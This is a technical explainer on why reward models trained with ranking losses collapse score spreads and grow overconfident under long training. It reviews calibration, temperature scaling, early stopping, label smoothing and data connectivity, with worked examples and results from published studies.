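Treat the five scores s_1, …, s_5 of a ranked list as free parameters trained by gradient descent. The theorem says that they grow as log t times the solution of

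minimise Σ s_i² subject to s_i − s_j ≥ 1 whenever response i ranks above response j.

If neighbours in the list are at least 1 apart, every other pair is too. The sum of squares is smallest when neighbours are exactly 1 apart and the scores average zero, so the solution is (2, 1, 0, −1, −2). This solution satisfies the KKT conditions because it is the sum of the neighbours' difference vectors with positive coefficients 2, 3, 3 and 2.

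Since the neighbouring pairs span all the comparisons, Soudry and colleagues' finer result on the residual also applies. If the steps are very small and t is the number of steps times the step size, the gaps between neighbours approach log(t/2), log(t/3), log(t/3) and log(t/2). At t = 1,000 these are about 6.2 at the ends of the list and 5.8 in the middle. Every list of five gets the same gaps, whatever its prompt. A list of n responses is also equally spaced, with a total spread of about (n − 1) log t, so in this limit a wider spread only means that annotators ranked more responses.

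Limiting the scores changes their spacing because it limits how far the slope of the loss can fall. When scores must stay between 0 and 1, the slope at the largest possible gap is still 54 percent of the slope at zero, so distant pairs still push strongly on the scores. The second of five responses is pushed up by its comparisons with the three below it and down only by its comparison with the one above, so it ends up at the upper limit. Without limits, the smallest gaps come to dominate the gradient, as they do with any separable data. In a ranked list, these are the gaps between neighbours, and the pushes from neighbours balance when the gaps are nearly equal.

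As the range of allowed scores grows, the spacing moves gradually from one limit to the other. Using the log-sigmoid of 4x on scores between 0 and 1 is equivalent to using the ordinary logistic loss on scores between 0 and 4. With five responses, the second-ranked one sits at 100 percent of the range when the range is 1, 82 percent when it is 4, and 75 percent (equal spacing) when it is 20. Reward models can produce gaps of several points, so equal spacing is probably the better approximation for short lists.

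The unbounded limit fixes the spread of each prompt's scores but not their average. Every comparison pushes one score up and another down by the same amount, so gradient descent on free scores never changes a prompt's average. Two prompts that start with averages of 0 and 3 keep those averages, even though their scores end up with the same spread. In the bounded case, every prompt has an average of 0.5. Adam maximises the max-norm margin on a linear model when every step uses the whole training set. Maximising that margin would fix the average too, at least when all lists are equally long. For example, five scores at least 1 apart fit between −2 and 2 in only one way.

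### Experiments with small and artificial data

Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model, for 10 epochs on 128 prompts with five responses each, and the spread of scores became much the same for all prompts. A network with 1.3 billion parameters can easily memorise this data, because a ranking of five responses carries about 7 bits of information and all 128 rankings together carry fewer than 900. The result supports the theory for cases where a network can fit every ranking, but it gives little idea of how many epochs this collapse would take on a large preference data set.

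Human rankings are noisy, so in the other experiment Song and colleagues controlled the true reward by setting it to the length of the response. They trained DeBERTa V3, a smaller language model, on 8,192 questions and made eight responses per question by cutting long answers to different lengths. For questions they labeled open-ended, the lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words. For the rest, labeled concrete, most responses had about 30 or about 60 words. They added a sentence to each prompt to indicate the type of question.

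For each utility, the scores for both types of question converged to the same distribution during training. The linear utility pushed the scores to the two ends, and −1/x spread them evenly. With the log-sigmoid, the two highest scores were almost equal, as were the two lowest. The exact optimum for eight responses under the log-sigmoid of 4x is (1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0), which also has two scores at each end. This match in shape is better evidence for the theory than the similarity between prompts, because many other failures could also make scores similar across prompts.

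The argument about free scores doesn't explain why collapse also appeared on 16 held-out questions, but the sentence added to indicate the type of question may. A network that scored length alone would give different spreads of scores to lists with different spreads of length. To give both types the same spread of scores, the network has to amplify small differences in length for concrete questions only, and the added sentence identifies those questions even when they are new. Real prompts have no such label, although their wording often indicates how open-ended they are. It is therefore uncertain whether an ordinary reward model that showed collapse on its training lists would also show it on new prompts.

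### Choosing the utility by prompt

If one utility for all prompts produces one spread, different utilities should produce different spreads. Song and colleagues call this prompt-aware training. The objective becomes

Σ over prompts of Σ U_prompt(r_i − r_j),

where U_prompt depends on how open-ended the prompt is. In the DeBERTa experiment they used −1/x for open-ended questions and x for concrete ones, with −1/x adjusted so that it also works for zero and negative gaps. Scores for open-ended questions then spread out evenly, and scores for concrete questions gathered near 0 and 1. The difference also held on the held-out questions.

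The method works as designed, but the new information comes from whoever chooses the utility, not from the comparisons. That person decides what spread each type of prompt should have, and training reproduces the choice. For a concrete question with four correct answers out of five, the linear utility would still give 1 to the top two and 0 to the bottom two. This utility specifies that answers should fall into two groups but not how large the groups are.

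Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, criticise the need to know the type of question beforehand. Labelling prompts takes extra work, and a complex question can have both open and closed parts. A language model could probably do most of the labelling today, so the mixed questions seem the more serious problem. For instance, a request to explain a proof and suggest applications needs scores that sharply separate right from wrong for the proof, but graded scores for the applications.

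Hong and colleagues propose to learn a separate scale τ for each pair instead. Their loss for a pair with score gap g is

τ log(1 + exp(−g/τ)) + ρτ,

where ρ is a constant and training chooses the τ between two limits that makes this loss smallest. If the true share of people who prefer one response is known, contested pairs get the lower limit and clear ones the upper limit. In a plot of their loss, the limits are 0.1 and 5. With these limits and a suitable ρ, a pair on which people split 70 to 30 gets a gap of 0.08, and a pair on which they split 95 to 5 gets a gap of 14.7. The ordinary logistic loss would give 0.85 and 2.9.

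This method does not remove reward collapse in the limit. During training, τ depends only on the current gap, so the loss after choosing τ is the same function of the gap for every prompt. This function is convex because the formula is jointly convex in g and τ. If each score can vary independently and each list has one consistent ranking, the scores that minimize the loss still depend only on rank. With no limits on the scores, they still end up equally spaced, but wider apart by a factor equal to the upper limit on τ. The scale can help earlier in training, when a pair's gap still reflects what it has in common with other pairs. Hong and colleagues report better policies in simulated robot control and with the language model Llama-2 7B, which is compatible with this explanation.

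Absolute ratings are another source of information about prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained small reward models on groups of four responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned the rating differences within each prompt, and another also learned the prompt's average rating. Each version was then used to keep the 30 percent of responses it scored highest across all prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses kept by the version that also learned averages were rated 0.118 points higher than those kept by the other, although it correctly ordered slightly fewer pairs of responses to the same prompt (75.3 percent against 76.1 percent). Both versions had a finite target for each difference, so training did not push either to give all prompts the same spread.

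### Do ordinary reward models collapse?

Most public preference data sets contain only one pair of responses per prompt. For such data, the theory predicts only that every training pair approaches the same score gap, or scores of 1 and 0 if scores are bounded. The score of a third response to the same prompt depends on what the network has learned from other prompts. Predicting reward collapse, in which every prompt gets the same distribution of scores, therefore requires data with several ranked responses per prompt or an additional assumption about how the network generalises.

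Giving every prompt the same spread also requires strict rankings. If annotators may declare ties and the loss leaves out tied pairs, the best scores depend on the prompt again. Suppose two of five answers are correct, and annotators treat the correct answers as tied with each other and the wrong ones as tied with each other. In the bounded case, the correct answers score 1 and the wrong ones 0. Without bounds, the maximum-margin solution is 0.6 log t for each correct answer and −0.4 log t for each wrong one. Both cases produce the two groups of scores that Song and colleagues want for factual questions, without a special utility. The reward model in *Command A* was trained on labels that can express such differences. Some labels reflected how strongly people preferred a response, and reliably tied pairs had a label of 0.5, for which the best score gap is zero.

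In measurements of ordinary reward models, the spread of scores differs between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a model trained on pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers scored 100 responses to each of 10 random test prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. Evenly spread scores would lie on a straight line, but the scores for most prompts deviated from one, some more than others. This counts against complete collapse in that model, although the test covered only ten prompts and used responses the model had not seen in training.

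Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the level of the scores rather than their spread. In six released reward models, between 34 and 64 percent of the variation in scores on one data set came from differences between prompts, while human ratings of the same responses showed almost no variation between prompts. At the bounded optimum, this share would be zero for lists of equal length. The result doesn't rule out the unbounded form of collapse, in which each prompt keeps its own level. Three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than pairs, so only the other three provide direct evidence about ranking losses.

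There seems to be no larger replication of the original experiments on human rankings. Developers are unlikely to come across the collapse by accident, because they usually train reward models for one epoch, while the GPT-Neo experiment used ten. A convincing test would need thousands of prompts with several ranked responses each. It should measure the spread and the level of the scores separately, on both training responses and new ones.

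Even if collapse did occur, an identical spread would not be harmful for every purpose. *InfAlign* deliberately creates one by replacing each score with the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. This spreads that policy's scores evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and keeps the responses in the same order. The transformed score is the optimal reward when the aim is to win as many comparisons as possible against the starting policy while staying close to it. An identical spread does no harm here because a win counts the same whether the better response is slightly or vastly better. In experiments, the transformed score gave a better trade-off than the original score on helpfulness and harmlessness. But selecting the best responses across many prompts depends on differences in average score between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of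 each prompt's average score, the selected responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful for all six models, although the order within each prompt had not changed.

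## Why does a model become overconfident about comparisons it has not seen?

On separable data, long training keeps enlarging the model's weights, which widens the score gap of every training pair, including pairs whose label most people would dispute. The same weights score new responses, so the model predicts near-certain preferences even for new pairs that it orders wrongly or that people are divided about. It is overconfident because its predicted probabilities are more extreme than the true frequencies.

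### One wrong pair is enough

Late in training, w is close to ŵ log t, so a new comparison with feature difference z has a gap of about (ŵ·z) log t. If ŵ·z is positive, the loss on that comparison goes to zero. If ŵ·z is −0.5, the gap is −0.5 log t, and the loss grows like 0.5 log t because the logistic loss is close to the size of the gap when the gap is very negative. No loss is below zero, so low losses on other comparisons cannot offset this growth. Soudry and colleagues conclude that if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one held-out example, the validation loss grows at least in proportion to log t.

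Accuracy depends only on the signs of the gaps, so it can improve while the validation loss rises. The average validation loss is roughly the product of log t, the share of pairs in the wrong order, and the average size of ŵ·z on those pairs. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1 million, log t doubles. If the average size stays the same, the share of wrong pairs has to halve over that period to keep the loss from rising.

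The CIFAR-10 network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs shows both trends:

| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

If nearly all the validation loss came from misclassified images, their average loss rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 means the network gives the true class a probability of about 2 in a million. The error fell mostly before epoch 400, while the network still misclassified a few training images.

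The loss on new pairs also rises in the earlier example of 1,000 contested pairs. In that example, 70 percent of people prefer the first kind of response, and each pair has a single label, so about 300 labels go against the majority. The model has one shared feature that marks the kind of response and one private feature for each training pair, all of size 1, so it can learn the general pattern and also memorise each label. A new pair has no trained private feature, so its gap equals the shared weight. The table shows the result of gradient descent on the summed loss, starting from zero and taking very small steps.

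| Time t | Training pairs in the right order | Predicted chance that the first kind wins a new pair | Average loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 70% | 71% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 100% | 91% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 1.00 |

The model orders 70 percent of new pairs correctly throughout training. All 1,000 comparisons affect the shared weight, so it settles near log(7/3), the correct gap, almost at once. Only one comparison affects each private weight, so those grow slowly. By about t = 1.5 they are large enough to put the 300 minority pairs in the right order. The minority pairs limit the shared weight at first, but their effect on it shrinks as their private weights grow, and the shared weight starts to rise again. It is 0.4 in the maximum-margin solution, so the gap on every new pair grows by about 0.4 log t. By t = 1,000 the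 loss on new pairs is well above 0.69, the loss from giving every pair a 50 percent chance.

### Errors of scale and errors of order

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, responses that it gives a 90 percent chance of winning should win 90 percent of the time. The model in the example loses its calibration during training only because the gaps between its scores become too wide. At t = 1,000, dividing every score by 3.8 brings the prediction for new pairs back to 70 percent.

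Developers can correct this overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide all scores by one number T, the temperature, and choose the T that gives the lowest logistic loss on held-out comparisons. One label per pair is enough, because all the pairs share the same T. The comparisons have to be new because, on separable training pairs, a smaller T always gives a lower loss, so the best T would be zero. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fits a temperature for each preference scorer on 11,026 pairs and evaluates it on 11,535 others.

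Temperature scaling divides scores by a positive number, which never changes which response scores higher, so it cannot fix responses ranked in the wrong order. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction by splitting the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible relabelling of the predictions would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and it measures how well the predictions separate the cases.

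They work out both parts for a linear model with two normally distributed classes. When applied to comparisons in random order, their formulas depend on the standard deviation s of the score gaps for a given winner and a number a that depends only on the direction of the weights. The model's accuracy is Φ(a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model is calibrated only when s = a. Otherwise, dividing its scores by a temperature of s/a calibrates it.

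A model with 75 percent accuracy has a = 1.35. Suppose long training has widened its gaps tenfold, to s = 13.5. It gives 79 percent of new comparisons a predicted probability above 99 percent, but gets only 80 percent of those right. Its average loss is about 2.05, three times the loss from guessing. Dividing the scores by 10 lowers the loss to 0.51 without changing any ranking. The calibration error is 1.54 and the refinement error is 0.51.

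Because validation loss mixes the two errors, it can be a poor guide to when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the validation error rate instead. Berta and colleagues found that the two errors usually reach their minimum at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and keeping that temperature. On three image data sets, this gave a lower test loss than choosing by raw validation loss, even when both chosen models were then temperature-scaled. It also helped on most of the larger tabular data sets, though results on small ones were noisy. For reward models, the method seems better than watching accuracy alone, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores.

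In related models, the scale error can be large but easy to reduce. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that all the general-purpose ones were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Fitting a single temperature cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *WildReward* (2026) used a similar correction with an added constant to bring that difference below 3 percent for a reward model. But that model learned ordered grades instead of comparisons, so this result doesn't show how well the correction works after long training on a logistic loss.

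A single temperature also works only if all gaps are too wide by the same factor. Of the two earlier pairs that trained side by side, one had ten split labels and a gap of 0.85, and the other had one label and a gap of 13.8. Dividing both gaps by 5 lowers the second prediction to a more reasonable 94 percent, but it also lowers the first from a correct 70 percent to 54 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that the right correction can differ between coding questions and creative writing, and that it goes out of date as the policy's responses change.

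### What stopping early guarantees

In the contested-pairs example, a model stopped at any time between t = 0.05 and t = 1 is almost perfectly calibrated on new pairs. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result in a much more general setting, where the features are normally distributed and a true weight vector w* generates the labels through the logistic function. People therefore disagree at a constant rate, but the training data are still separable because there are at least as many features as examples.

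The proof rests on an inequality for gradient descent from zero with small enough steps. If L is the average training loss, then for every weight vector u,

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

As long as the training loss is at or above L(u), it follows that ‖w(t) − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖. The weights are then no farther from u than they were at the start, so they are at most twice as long as u. Let u be the true weights w*, which have a substantial training loss because the labels are noisy. A model with a lower training loss than w* has begun to fit the noise, so training stops when the loss first reaches L(w*). At that point the weights fit the training data as well as w* does and are at most twice as long.

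With this stopping rule, the expected loss on new data approaches its lowest possible value and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples n grows. This still holds if w* is infinitely long, in which case u keeps only its most important components. When the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i² and the true weights decline fast enough, the excess loss shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−2/3), so a thousand times more data makes it roughly a hundred times smaller.

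The rule needs w*, which nobody knows, so Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for the best stopping time rather than as a practical method. On the contested pairs, the rule would stop training slightly too early, when the predicted probability for a new pair is about 67 percent. Developers have to estimate the stopping time from held-out comparisons.

If training continues forever, the expected loss on new data becomes infinite. The calibration error stays above a positive constant, however large n is, because in the limit every predicted probability is 0 or 1. When people split 70 to 30 on a pair, the squared error of such a prediction is 0.09 if the order is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

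Long training can also worsen the order of the scores. Wu and colleagues prove this for problems in which only a few features matter and the number of features exceeds the number of examples, n, by a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every weight vector that fits all the training labels then has an error rate above the lowest possible one by at least a constant divided by √(log n). Halving this minimum gap requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10 million billion. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the loss and the error rate on new data were low at a suitable stopping time and rose once the model fitted every label.

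This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 result, where the error rate kept falling. Label noise probably explains the difference. Nearly all CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so fitting the last few does little harm, whereas a large share of preference labels go against the majority. The lower bound does not cover every problem with noisy labels, though. Wu and colleagues cite other high-dimensional settings in which the maximum-margin solution orders new examples well despite the noise. Training a reward model for a long time and then rescaling its scores is therefore risky, because temperature scaling cannot repair the order if training has damaged it.

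Stopping after t steps also has much the same effect as weight decay with a penalty strength of λ = 1/(ηt). For any convex and smooth loss, the two solutions are at most 45 degrees apart, and the early-stopped weight vector is between 0.59 and 3.4 times as long as the penalised one.

### Responses that few people have compared

One stopping time has suited every pair so far, but it may not when people compare some responses much more often than others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, attribute both the overfitting of reward models and policies that exploit their errors to this imbalance. They use a multi-armed bandit, a simple model with a fixed set of options, called arms, each with its own true reward. The arms can represent responses to a single prompt.

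Suppose three arms have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. People compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, but arm 1 with arm 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give the gap between arms 1 and 2 with a standard error of about 0.07. Arm 1 wins the single comparison with arm 3 with probability 0.73, and the best-fitting scores put whichever arm wins infinitely far ahead of the other. So there is a 27 percent chance that arm 3 ends up infinitely far ahead of arm 1, even though arm 1 is the best.

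Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant, doesn't help in either case. If arm 1 wins, its gap over arm 3 is too wide, but scaling would also shrink its gap over arm 2, which is already right. If arm 3 wins, the order is wrong, and scaling doesn't change the order.

Early stopping helps here because the two gaps change at very different speeds. When gradient descent on the summed loss starts from equal scores, the gap between arms 1 and 2 is close to its correct value by t = 0.01. If arm 3 won its comparison, its score passes arm 1's only at about t = 0.6.

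Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a problem with three arms in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the best-fitting scores exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison is drawn at random, and the pair of arms 1 and 3 has a 1/n chance of being drawn each time. The probability that this pair comes up exactly once is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36. Arm 3 then wins with probability at least 0.26, so the probability of both events is at least 0.36 × 0.26, or just over 0.09.

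The theorem describes the infinite limit. In a real run, the loss it predicts would be hard to notice because the rare pair makes up only 1/n of new comparisons. With n = 1,000 and a wrong gap of 20, the pair adds about 0.015 to the average loss. The wrong ranking matters more, since a policy that maximizes the score will choose arm 3. Such ranking errors also become almost certain when there are many rare arms. If ten arms with a true score of 0 each meet arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96 percent.

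A second result explains why the usual practice of making one or two passes through the data can work well. After a single gradient step from equal scores, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with arm 3. Wins minus losses are then 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3, so arm 1 is clearly first and arm 3's score has barely moved.

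These totals depend on how often people compared a response as well as how good it is. Arms 2 and 3 are equally good, yet their totals are far apart. A response that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons gets a total of 100 (wins minus losses), while one that wins all 9 of its comparisons gets only 9. One training step therefore keeps lucky winners from scoring high, but it does so by giving low scores to all responses with few comparisons, including the excellent ones.

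### Iterative Data Smoothing

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose aims to keep this caution about rare pairs while letting well-studied pairs reach their correct gaps. It changes the labels during training. Each comparison starts with a label y of 1 for the response that won. Every epoch then has two steps:

1. Train the model on the current labels, with the loss −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the original winner is better.
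2. Replace each label y with (1 − β)y + βp, a mixture of the old label and the new prediction.

The experiments on language models use β = 0.7. If the model predicts 0.6 for a comparison after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The score gap that minimizes the loss is then 0.94, instead of infinity for a label of 1.

The size of the score gap depends on whether the gap or the labels change faster. If a pair has many comparisons, the gap reaches the value that matches the observed frequency before the labels change much. If a pair has few, the labels move towards the model's initial prediction of one half before the gap opens, so the gap stays small.

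Iterative Data Smoothing still needs early stopping. When some labels for a pair conflict, training can settle only at a score gap of zero and a label of one half, so with unlimited data the method eventually gives all responses the same score. The theorem that supports the method covers a middle period, long enough for the score gaps of common pairs to settle but too short for their labels to drift. Stopping at the right time should be easier if β is small.

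For a pair with a single label, the usual case in preference data, the result is different. Let the gap g be a free parameter that changes at the rate α(y − p), while the label changes at the rate β(p − y). The two changes always have the same ratio, so y = 1 − (β/α)g throughout. Both stop when y = p, which gives

1/(1 + exp(g)) = (β/α)g.

This is the equation for the best gap under weight decay, with β/α as the strength of the penalty. The gap ends at 3.4 if β/α is 0.01 and at 0.05 if it is 10. So for isolated pairs, smoothing the labels has the same effect as penalising the scores, and the limit is finite but not zero. In a network, where pairs share parameters, the labels also reflect what the model has learned from other comparisons, unlike ordinary weight decay.

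In the bandit tests, Zhu and colleagues used 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms. Under the ordinary loss, the expected loss on new comparisons eventually rose, while under Iterative Data Smoothing it fell until it levelled off. A third method, which subtracts a margin of uncertainty from the score of each rarely compared arm, also overfitted, probably because the scores had no upper limit and a finite correction could not cancel a lead that kept growing. The researchers ran only one random seed, and outcomes in this setting depend heavily on which arms win the rare comparisons.

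The larger tests used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and relabelled the comparisons by sampling from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters then trained on these labels. They began to overfit after one or two epochs with the ordinary loss, but with smoothing the test loss continued to fall, and the policies trained on the resulting scores kept improving for longer.

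The comparison is less clean because the smoothing runs went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, to keep a bad set of labels from harming the model. This alone would prevent much of the rise in loss. Another variant keeps the original labels but gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. In theory, it would stay at the correct scores once it reached them, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary tests, so good behaviour in the limit is evidently a poor predictor of how a method does over a few epochs.

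### Margin and connectivity

Most real responses appear in only one comparison, so how well a reward model orders a new pair depends on how much the pair has in common with the training comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues describe this with two quantities. The first is the true score gap of the new pair, which they call its margin, although they do not divide it by the size of the weights. The model orders the pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself. The second quantity, connectivity, controls how large that error can be.

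The connectivity is the lowest value of a ratio over all pairs of score functions that the network could represent. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two functions' gaps over the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores over test responses to the same prompt. If the connectivity is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still rank the test responses very differently.

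When each response to a single prompt has its own free score, the connectivity is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that records how often people compare each pair. For the three arms, with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and one of the other, the connectivity is 0.0045. An even split would give 1.5. The upper bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is more than 300 times larger for the lopsided data.

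These bounds apply only if all scores lie between fixed limits −B and B. The logistic loss is nearly flat at large score gaps, so two models with almost the same loss can have very different gaps. Raising B from 1 to 5 weakens the bound by a factor of more than 2,000. The theory is therefore most useful for models whose training is stopped early or whose scores are limited in some other way.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. For each of four preference data sets, they trained a linear head on frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs. All four heads then ranked the same test responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with another reward model as the judge.

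| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but does better than the two safety data sets, which cover the test comparisons poorly. Connectivity does not fully explain accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. Four data sets are also too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them.

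The margins in the table come from the trained models, so they are not the true gaps in the theory. If they are plain score gaps, as the definition suggests, the heads are extremely overconfident. A gap of 10 means a predicted probability of 99.995 percent, while accuracy is between 74 and 82 percent. The theory makes such gaps plausible, because a head with about 4,000 features and 10,000 comparisons is close to the threshold at which data become separable.

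Developers can change both the target gap and connectivity by changing how they collect comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a common method: draw N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best one, and pair it with a rejected response. If the rejected response is an independent draw and there are many possible responses, the target gap between two responses is about (N − 1) log(F/F′), where F and F′ are the shares of all draws that the first and second responses are better than. For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.4 with N = 2 and 2.8 with N = 8. But a larger N also puts a top response in nearly every comparison, so connectivity falls and the model learns less about the middle of the range.

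Which effect matters more depends on the amount of data. In a synthetic test, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts, the advantage of a large N shrank with more data but did not reverse. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 with N = 2, although the N = 2 comparisons required half as many generated responses in total.

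In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N draws as the chosen one. If the judge ranks responses by a fixed score, as another reward model does, the higher-scoring response wins every time. The labels never conflict, so even with unlimited data, no finite scores minimize the loss for a network that can represent the judge's ranking. Near-certain predictions would correctly forecast that judge's choices but would be overconfident about the choices of people who disagree with one another.

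## What do reward models trained for several epochs show?

The theory of separable data describes what happens after the model ranks every training pair correctly. Developers report problems much sooner, in the second epoch or even the first. Few published experiments go beyond one epoch, so most of the evidence on long training is indirect.

### Why one epoch became the standard

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all these pairs into one data set. Such a pass resembles several epochs because the pairs overlap. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass can update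 the network on it eight times. The eight pairs of neighbours also determine the whole ranking, so the other 28 pairs add no information.

They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. This reduced computation, because the network processes each response only once per pass, and it improved both accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons. They trained for one epoch because more epochs clearly worsened the held-out loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference.

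In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that one epoch gave the best results. They tried longer schedules when training a reward model with 72 billion parameters on 82,000 pairs for a family of Nvidia reasoning models. With batches of 256 pairs, an epoch is only about 320 steps. They judged their reward models mainly by accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons. Wider score gaps alone cannot change accuracy, so if they compared the schedules this way, longer training cannot have improved the order of the responses.

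This agrees with *Command A*, where the second epoch gave poor results, and with the experiments of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, where reward models trained on the ordinary loss began to overfit after one or two epochs.

### Four tests of generalisation

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reward models separately on new prompts and on responses from new language models. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained on one pair of responses for each of 51,200 prompts.

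The first test used the other two responses to the training prompts. The second used new prompts with responses from the same pool of models. The third and fourth used responses from four language models outside the pool, to the training prompts and the new prompts respectively. The results below are for Qwen2.5 3B. Most were reported as Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and the table converts these to accuracy.

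| Training loss | Same prompts, same models | New prompts, same models | Same prompts, new models | New prompts, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Logistic with sum-to-zero penalty | 85.4% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Hinge, which stops at a fixed gap | 84.9% | 84.9% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Logistic plus a push on each score | 84.5% | 84.3% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
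| Logistic on a normalised gap | 82.7% | 83.0% | 76.5% | 76.4% |

New prompts made almost no difference, but responses from new models caused a drop of about six percentage points. Noisy labels cannot explain this drop, because ArmoRM always picks the response it scores higher. The reward model must have learned something about the 17 original models' responses that did not apply to the new models' responses.

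Hong and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to too much variation in the lengths of the hidden vectors. A score is the length of the head's weight vector times the length of the hidden vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. After training, the weight vector's length was within about 2 percent of its starting value of 1. But the hidden vectors of preferred and rejected responses moved steadily apart during the epoch, and the distances between them became more varied.

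The learning rate alone may explain why the head hardly changed. For the 3B models, the rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to zero over about 400 steps. If the optimizer was Adam, as is usual, no weight could move by much more than 0.0006 in total. The head's weights start at a typical size of about 0.02, so the head's length could change by only about 3 percent. Almost all the growth in the score gaps must therefore have come from the features. In the maximum-margin theorem, by contrast, the features are fixed and the head grows.

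Hong and colleagues define the hidden vector as the vector that the head multiplies. In Llama and Qwen models, this is the output of the final normalisation layer, which limits how much the vector's length can vary. They do not discuss this layer, but the lengths they plot vary little, from about 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 90.8 to 92.8 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Differences in length this small can have little direct effect on the scores. Lengthening a vector by 7 percent without turning it raises a score of 5 to only 5.35. Small changes in direction matter much more. With a head of length 1 and a hidden vector of length 180, the score changes from 5 to −5 when the cosine of the angle between them changes from 0.028 to −0.028. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on that angle. The uneven lengths are more plausibly a symptom of features that respond differently to new data than the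 cause of the errors.

### What the sum-to-zero penalty bounds

Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the logistic loss to restrain the hidden vectors. The penalty is λ times the square of the average score in the batch, with λ set to 0.001 in the four tests. Across four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, this version did best in all twelve tests with new prompts or new response models. Its lead over the plain logistic loss ranged from less than 0.1 to 1.2 points.

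The penalty doesn't limit the score gaps. If the two responses in every pair score +g/2 and −g/2, their average is zero for any g. A network that can set each score freely can therefore still drive the total loss towards zero by increasing g, and on separable data the loss has no minimum.

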